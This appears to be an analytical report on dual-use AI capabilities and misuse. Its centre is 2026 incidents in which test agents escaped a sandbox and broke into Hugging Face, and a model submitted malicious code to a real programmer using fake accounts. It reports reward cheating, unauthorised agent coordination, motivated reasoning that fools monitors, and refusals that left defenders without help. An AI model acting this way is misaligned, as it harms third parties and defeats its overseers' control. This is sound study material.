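Each model had only one attempt at each request, so small differences may be due to chance. The scoring also counts a refusal as correct for every exploit request. Penetration testers and software makers need exploits, as the work on Firefox showed, so some of these refusals would turn away people doing their jobs. The test measures how well a system follows one reasonable policy for anonymous users, and a developer with verified customers might want a different policy.

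### The cost of each error

Refusing to help honest users can leave them without help in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, frontier models refused to assist Hugging Face's defenders with critical parts of the response. The defenders switched to open-weight models that they ran themselves. A smaller organisation might not have had the staff or the computers to do that.

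Helping a malicious user can do far more harm to other people than a needless refusal. The Russian-speaking spies, for example, took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority. Linder and colleagues note that a small share of attacks causes most of the damage, while defenders benefit gradually over many ordinary requests. A developer who counts errors without weighing the harm each one does will therefore miss the worst ones, since one answer to the wrong person could do more harm than a thousand needless refusals.

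The effects of a refusal also depend on what people do next. In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform served virologists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. It automatically sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Research on one dangerous virus continued anyway, and Claude still helped edit the write-ups.

Verified access is meant to reduce both errors by using information that isn't in the request. A developer checks who its users are and gives known professionals more help than anonymous users. Linder and colleagues describe checks ranging from basic registration to the identity checks that banks make. The venom and toxin cases were among those that led Anthropic to call for such checks in advanced biology.

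Suppose that 10,000 honest people and 10 malicious ones send identical requests. A developer who has only the text must help all of them or none. If a check that uses other information admits 7,000 of the honest people and one of the malicious ones, the developer turns away 3,000 honest people, compared with 10,000 if it refused everyone. It helps one malicious person, compared with ten if it helped everyone. This may be much better than either extreme, though both kinds of error remain.

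The check is reliable only if the account holder is the person using the account. In several of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole customers' access keys and ran attacks at the customers' expense and under their names. One political hacker used only stolen keys for a month. Another group sent victims to a fake verification page that passed their details to the real one. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the attackers took over the verified session. The Binance thieves would also have appeared to be an employee.

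Developers therefore have to keep monitoring accounts after verifying them. If a hospital's account suddenly starts scanning foreign ministries, the developer should review it, even if a real hospital opened it. This monitoring, which Anthropic argues is necessary for safe access to advanced biology, requires the developer to keep some record of what customers ask. The virologists' platform had used a service that stored no data, which hid the content of their requests. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want the same privacy, but they may have to give up some of it to get the most capable models.

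## Unintended behaviour: harm that no user sought

A model can also cause harm when everyone using it means well. In July 2026, AI agents broke into one company's systems and, in a separate case, tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. The people running the agents were testing the models' hacking ability and wanted neither result. Some observers attributed these incidents to the models' capabilities and others to their tendencies, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

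### What each explanation predicts

If a model is capable of breaking into a hardened server, a skilled tester with good tools and enough attempts should eventually get it to do so. Knowing this does not help predict what the model will do when a hospital clerk asks it to tidy a spreadsheet, which depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do unasked. A model can have a propensity to attempt break-ins even if almost every attempt would fail.

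Propensity is harder to test. AISI points out that an alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, so testers have to create the chance without asking for the bad behaviour or revealing that they are watching. In one such test, AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted any, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

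Serious harm of this kind usually needs both. Suppose a firm runs an agent 100,000 times, the agent tries to break into somebody else's system in 0.1% of runs, and 1% of those attempts succeed. The firm should expect one break-in. If a more capable version tries just as often but succeeds 30% of the time, it should expect 30. Training that made attempts a hundred times rarer would bring the figure down to 0.3. (All these figures are invented.)

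Ability and propensity can affect each other, since a model may give up on a plan that looks too difficult. But they don't always rise together. In AISI's hacking tests, every model tried to cheat some of the time, and the more capable models showed no clear tendency to do it more often. AISI concluded that the details of training have a large influence.

This suggests how to choose between the explanations after an incident. If one model misbehaves much more than another of similar ability in the same situation, the two probably differ in propensity. If a model stops misbehaving when someone changes its instructions, it can't have stopped because it lacked the ability.

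### Errors, forbidden means and misread permission

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent might simply make a mistake and delete a folder of invoices because it took them for duplicates. It might pursue the assigned goal by forbidden means, such as searching a colleague's private files for an administrator's password it needs. Or it might misunderstand what it is permitted to do and treat another program's note saying "approved for deletion" as the owner's consent.

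Better information should prevent the deleted invoices and the misplaced trust in the note. It wouldn't help with the password if the agent already knew the files were private. Researchers can therefore learn something about the cause of an incident by replaying it with the correct information and checking whether the model still does the same thing.

Much unintended behaviour requires no dual-use capability. A model that flatters its users may praise a hopeless business plan and cost someone their savings, and a model that invents facts may give a lawyer a court ruling that doesn't exist. Both harms can be serious and common, but a model that can't write software exploits could cause them just as easily.

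In other cases, the capability determines how serious the harm is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They included made-up results and escapes from test environments. Both can come from the same tendency to get a task marked as done by any available route. An agent without hacking skills might give its user a false report, while one that is good at finding software flaws might break into a stranger's computers.

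### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in its products. The models left their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test, and they broke into its production systems to get them, although nobody had told them to target the company.

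An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, their work showed that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found one another on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

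On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its first statement and filed it under "Security". The company called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It briefly mentioned a need for better alignment. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) focused mainly on alignment. It described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and identified four patterns behind them: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

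The security label fits the severity of the incident. A weaker model that pursued the answers just as persistently would probably have got stuck long before it reached another company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had crossed a "critical" threshold for hacking.

But hacking ability doesn't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They could have used the same skill on the programs they had been assigned, or reported that they couldn't solve the task. Some agents that found the message board refused to join in, including one that reasoned the activity was "clearly unethical". OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.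 The instructions and software don't make a model a hundred times worse at hacking, so most of the change must be in its propensity to attack infrastructure.

There is also good evidence of misalignment, which OpenAI uses to mean that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend. METR and Redwood found that the agents often recognised that attacking real companies was outside their assignment, and that most carried on. One explained its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it". Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The agents also put a lot of effort into making their cheating look legitimate.

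Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. The test also added pressure because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198.

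The agents' conduct involved more than one kind of unintended behaviour. They cheated by breaking into another company, which was a forbidden means to a goal that OpenAI had set. Some agents then stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access for the group, which is closer to acquiring a new aim. The agents were also mistaken about the grading system. Most already had the correct answers but believed that it would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score.

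One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. No agent had the right to approve an attack on someone else's company.

The episode is therefore better classified as misalignment, and the models' hacking ability explains its severity. However, the evidence about the agents' reasoning is incomplete. Axios reports that METR and Redwood examined only a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes.

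Neither label covers OpenAI's failure to notice. Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together several incidents with different causes, and that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. An OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board and the internet in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

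### Whether the agents only did what OpenAI asked

OpenAI told its models to hack and reduced their reluctance to do so. A natural objection is that the agents obeyed their instructions and that any fault lies with whoever wrote them. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos similarly explains that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers explicitly train them not to.

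Instructions matter, as the objection says. If OpenAI had told the agents to stop when a task seemed impossible, or had used ChatGPT's standing instructions, there would probably have been far less trouble. The objection also counts against any suggestion that the agents were hostile to OpenAI or Hugging Face. Their actions consistently aimed at getting test answers.

The assignment was to exploit particular programs that OpenAI had supplied. This did not give the agents permission to attack other systems, even if nobody had forbidden it. OpenAI could not have permitted an attack on Hugging Face in any case, because it did not own the systems. The agents' notes also show that many of them understood the limits of the task. Some agents declined to take part, so the instructions alone did not determine the outcome.

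*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts most of the objection's premises but still treats the event as misalignment, calling it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. On this view, excessive obedience to a narrow goal is one of the main forms of misalignment, so showing that the agents were trying to pass the test doesn't show that they were aligned.

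In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says that hacking law depends on a person knowingly hacking a website, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A law written for deliberate intruders may therefore fit the case badly. But classifying the conduct as unintended doesn't excuse the company, because a company can still be careless in how it sets up and supervises a test.

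### The British test and its replays

AISI had its own incident later the same month. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, it didn't have to escape from anything.

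In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to the project of a real programmer who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The programmer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests that it misread what it was permitted to do. If so, the model should have stopped once it had clear evidence that the programmer was real.

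In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the run. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

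The team let the model resume its task from each version for up to 50 turns, using a simulator without internet access to produce the results of its actions. They ran the resumed task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model from each version whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the programmer was within the scope of the test.

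With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, where "continued" means that it prepared or carried out a further step. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when asked directly but didn't act on it while working, so the simple version of the misread-permission explanation fails. The result with the explicit ban is encouraging, because the ban stopped the model most of the time and facts about harm had not. Still, 12% is a high failure rate for such a plain instruction, and with only 25 runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

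Järviniemi and colleagues think the model showed a kind of "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions leaned towards whatever would let it continue the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the programmer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the programmer was real, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In about a third, it argued that the test had to be solvable, so the programmer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the programmer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

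Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that all the clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the programmer was real. A model arguing that the programmer was real therefore had good arguments available and less reason to use bad ones. Repeating the experiment with a simulated target would be a fairer test. This problem doesn't affect the evidence from the attack's persistence under 16 clarifications.

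Other models had the same gap between answers and actions to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap depended on the question, however. When the team asked only whether the programmer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had a clear gap.

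### Two very different zeros

To test whether the July run was a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an unrelated third party. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party and, when it did not, the main reasons it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
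|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the score probably means something different for each model. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or outside its task, so its rate might stay low even if the attack became easier. From the rates alone, a developer could mistake a temporary lack of ability for good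 conduct.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities in July "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) also mentions severe overreach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already separated a failure of operational security from two problems with the model itself: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

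Anthropic had also studied four similar incidents in tests built by an outside partner. It said the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue. The models therefore had much more reason to misread what they were permitted to do than in AISI's test. Anthropic still found that their reasoning was biased, though it considered the misalignment narrow and found no single root cause. Its audits before release had not detected the problem.

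### What switching off the safeguards changes

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the British incident "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers. That is a fair reason not to assume ordinary customers will see the same results, but the two settings he mentions affect different things.

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests or actions doesn't change what the model tends to do. Switching it off reveals that tendency, much as it reveals capability in a test of hacking skill. Reducing refusals, however, changes the model's own behaviour. OpenAI had both removed classifiers and reduced refusals, so its incident is a poorer guide to how the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol behaves.

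AISI says its test conditions don't reflect the commercial use of Mythos 5, but a security team could recreate much of the set-up by giving the model internet access and a very hard task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the invited organisations receive Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5.

The difficulty of the task also limits what this case shows. AISI had misconfigured the challenge so that it had no apparent solution, which, according to Cyber Daily, "pushed" the models towards more transgressive ideas. A model with an easier route to the data might never have looked for a stranger to attack. Impossible tasks also occur in ordinary work, such as repairing a program whose source code is missing, but nobody knows how often they provoke similar behaviour.

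The replays were also simulated, and models sometimes notice this. A model may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better than usual if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. In 89% of its runs on the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test.

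None of this changes what happened in the original incident, which involved a real programmer and the real internet. The incident shows that a model already available to customers will, under some conditions, attack a stranger without being asked to, but not how common those conditions are. Järviniemi and colleagues say their findings may not extend beyond hacking challenges.

### Why the remedies differ

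Most defences against misuse depend on identifying malicious users. Identity checks, account bans and limits on suspicious users would not have helped in July, because the users were OpenAI's own evaluators and a British government institute, and any verification scheme would have approved both.

Developers can instead train models to behave better. OpenAI is now rewarding its models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original permissions. In the invented example with 100,000 runs, this would reduce the number of attempts. But the model would keep the ability, and the training offers much less protection against an extortionist who gets round the model's refusals, since he makes the attempts on purpose. A thief who copied the model could also retrain it to undo the improvements.

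Removing the hacking ability would help against both the extortionist and the cheating agent. It would also deprive defenders of a tool for finding and repairing flaws, and it wouldn't remove the agent's tendency to cheat. The agent might invent its results instead, which is less dangerous but still useless to the person who asked for them.

The protection a secure test environment provides doesn't depend on why a model misbehaves. AISI (2026) argues that such environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Agents used by ordinary customers are harder to contain, because many need access to the internet and real accounts to be useful.

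Monitoring can work in both settings. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since the company improved the monitor during the investigation with the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

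Motivated reasoning makes such monitors less reliable. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its permissions would be less vulnerable to this reasoning, but people would first have to specify those permissions. AISI did not tell the models in its July test to avoid social engineering, and said afterwards that the need for such an instruction had not been clear for models that had already had alignment training.

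## Abilities discovered only after release

Users sometimes discover what a model can do long after its developer has released it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions an early case in which people noticed that language models solved problems much better when told to reason step by step. It also mentions that, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction.

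The step-by-step prompt revealed a capability, not a fault, because the models could already reason better. The odd string revealed unwanted behaviour, which is a fault whatever else the model can do. The break-in at Hugging Face also mainly revealed behaviour, since OpenAI was already measuring its models' hacking ability at the time. A developer that learns of a fault should try to correct it, whereas a newly discovered ability may need no correction but may require the developer to reconsider who should have access.

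### Why testers miss abilities

Anderljung and colleagues called late discovery part of the "unexpected capabilities problem". They observed that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Developers therefore can't reliably predict the next model's abilities. They also can't test for everything, because a general-purpose model might be good at an enormous number of tasks. After release, users add tools and further training, sometimes very inventively. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of its abilities.

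The paper concluded that regulation should continue after release, and that developers should repeat their risk assessments when they learn something significant. In 2023 this was mostly a warning, because the models in use did not yet appear to have abilities that could cause severe harm.

Some abilities are discovered only after release because testers did not look for them. A company that tests whether its model can help with weapons or hacking has little reason to try it on a coded letter from 1809. A developer's training goals are a poor guide to what it should test, because abilities can be by-products of training for something else, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking skill was.

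Testers may also look for the right ability but elicit it badly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. Without a description of the prompts, tools and budget, a score is therefore weak evidence about the model itself. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's result a lower bound, because an outsider with better software or more computing power may exceed it. The paper concedes that this is a good reason to restrict access, but also argues that independent testers should have the resources to try.

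A benchmark score is not necessarily a lower bound on how well a model will do in real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. A model may therefore do better on the benchmark than on messier tasks of the same kind.

### How much ordinary tests understate

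*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of additions made after a model's initial training. It reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. It compared these by estimating how much more computing power the initial training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Further training for such an improvement typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so it was within reach of many people who could never afford to build a frontier model.

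Developers now build many of these techniques into their products, so the 2023 estimates do not show how much ability remains hidden in a current model. Recent work has concentrated on a simpler method, letting the model work for longer. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that a model can process in one attempt.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger inference compute budgets than usual and let them submit many answers. The gains varied widely between tests.

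| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

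The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. In half the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Most people who ask a hard question don't get such feedback, but attackers do, because they can see whether an exploit works.

This may be why hacking tests are especially sensitive to the token budget. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the previous year look about 60% faster. No model tested could complete AISI's practice network, The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

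The extra tokens cost little for a single attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI noted in its work on practice networks that users need no special skill to pay for more tokens. But each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so the cost of further improvement rises steeply.

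These studies didn't test advice on laboratory work, where feedback is slow and a model can't check its own suggestions. Tests may understate that ability less than abilities in other fields, though this is a guess from the pattern in those fields.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which affects whether developers can predict them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that many abilities are absent from smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests.

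Suppose successive models get each digit of a ten-digit sum right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If the digits are independent and the test counts only completely correct answers, the models score 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Per-digit accuracy rises in equal steps, but on a graph of the test scores the first two models would appear unable to add, and the last would seem to have acquired the ability suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that any steadily rising score appears to jump if the test records only whether it has passed a threshold.

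Right-or-wrong scoring can't fully explain the reported jumps in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, it measured the probability each model gave the correct answer and the error across all its probabilities. Both measures still improved only after the training loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen below a certain point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that altering a few of the components that relate words to one another could bring out some abilities before they arose naturally. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all, and researchers still can't generally tell which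 ones reflect a real change inside the model.

Partial credit should give developers advance warning of a jump that comes only from pass-or-fail scoring, but it may give none if the ability itself jumps. AISI uses a form of partial credit when it counts how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes. Pass-or-fail scoring is still often right for estimating harm, because an exploit that almost works doesn't give an attacker access.

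Even if a model is suddenly far better than its predecessor at some task, a tester who tries that task before release will discover the gain.

### Old ciphers and old games

In autumn 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded letter that one of Napoleon's generals received in 1809. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, skills that normally belong to different specialists. Church told AFP he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution for him. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Tomokiyo says people have used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

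The number of solutions was a surprise, but the ability was not entirely unexpected. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) had already tested older OpenAI models on encrypted postcards, most of which used simple ciphers. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported another solution in early September, though a reader's comment linked to an attempted refutation. The historian Benjamin Breen tried new models on old letters the week they were released. He thought they could help solve open historical problems, which he said they could not have done a year earlier (Breen, 2026, *AI labs need to start funding historical research*). Users therefore seem to have found a new ability quickly, rather than one that had gone unnoticed in old models for years.

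Breaking historical ciphers isn't dual-use in the sense that matters here, because information as old as the positions of Napoleon's troops can't be used to do severe harm. Breaking modern encryption would be dual-use, because it could expose bank transfers and medical records but also help researchers reject weak methods before people rely on them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this is a good time for AI to get better at breaking encryption, since the world is already replacing its older methods. Success with old ciphers is poor evidence that a model can break modern encryption, which is designed to resist far more powerful attacks.

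Nothing went wrong in the cipher case, unless one counts the disappointment of hobbyists. One told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless."

The case of video games is less harmless. Hobbyists decompile commercial games, rebuilding the source code from the finished programs, to preserve the games, modify them or run them on new machines. Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take a team years. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the "community aspect" of the work.

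Specialists had reason to expect this skill too, though its effect on the hobby was harder to foresee. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models try to rebuild existing programs, and AISI reported in July that a recent model had made progress on the test that would have taken an engineer weeks.

A model's ability to work out how a program works is dual-use when it is good enough, because attackers need to do the same with software whose source code they can't get. Rebuilding a game for a new console is one of the less dangerous uses of this ability. The ability in the game case is therefore dual-use, unlike the one in the cipher case, though curious users of general-purpose models discovered both.

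The problems with the games were ordinary misuse at worst, because people caused them and the models did what their users asked. Some people took others' unfinished code, had AI complete it and rushed out barely working versions. Many of the hobby projects had been careful about copyright. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, they used no leaked material and required players to supply their own copy of the game. Koebler also reports complaints from small developers that people regularly steal their games by cloning them with AI.

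### What a clean test result means

The label "not known to be dual-use" describes only what testing has found so far. Suppose a developer releases a model that fails every hacking task with a limit of 2 million tokens. A year later, somebody raises the limit to 50 million, and the model breaks into a well-defended server with the same trained parameters. If a capability is what a model can do when people equip and test it well, the model was dual-use on the day of its release, and the developer's classification was wrong.

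The answer is less clear if the model succeeds only with a tool invented after its release. It would be odd to blame the developer for not testing with a tool that didn't exist, but the people running the server now face the same danger either way. The sensible solution is to date every classification and state the tools, further training and budget it is based on, so that later testers can see what has changed.

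*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous capability exists. Some negative results also deserve more confidence than others. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a result becomes informative, by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. A failure after that point is better evidence of a real limit, though a new tool could still change the result.

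### Warning defenders first

Someone who discovers an ability after release has to decide whom to tell. In 2024, the researchers who had looked for a standard definition of dual-use capabilities and found none interviewed 66 experts and proposed a procedure for reporting such discoveries. They adapted it from the way security researchers report software flaws.

A "finder" is whoever identifies the capability, whether the developer, a hired evaluator, a government institute or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a "coordinator", preferably an office in the US government, which decides how serious the report is and passes it to "defenders". These could be government agencies, AI companies or, for a biological capability, companies that make DNA. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before others learn of the capability or get access to it.

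In the researchers' worked example, a company discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the finding and informs the National Security Council, while the company strengthens its protections against theft of the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws so they can be repaired. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

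The example is coherent but optimistic. Defenders have a year in it, while OpenAI's Greg Brockman put the lead over downloadable models at a few months. The discovery also comes before release, when only the developer has the model. If an outsider finds the same ability in a model that anyone can download, attackers can get the model even if the coordinator keeps the report confidential. Unlike a software flaw, which the software's maker can repair, the ability can't be removed from copies that other people control, so defenders have to protect whatever it threatens.

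People who discovered such abilities also had reasons not to report them. Companies feared leaking trade secrets, and independent researchers had no obvious office to contact. Proving the ability could sometimes be a crime, for example if the only way to confirm a design for a controlled drug was to make it.

American federal policy includes only parts of this procedure. The duty to report test results ended when President Trump revoked President Biden's order. Trump's voluntary tests cover only hacking ability and take place before release, so they do little to help a researcher who finds a new ability in a model already on sale.

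Companies have done some of the coordinating themselves. Anthropic followed much of the worked example when it gave Mythos Preview to large software makers before any general release, though with a company acting as coordinator. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government quickly of serious jailbreaks, but a jailbreak is a failure of safeguards and doesn't necessarily involve a new ability.

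In Britain, the government's AISI looks for dual-use abilities in AI models, and the National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations defend against them. AISI's December report on GPT-6 Astra prompted the centre to warn organisations, but Astra had been on the market since September, and attackers could also read the report.
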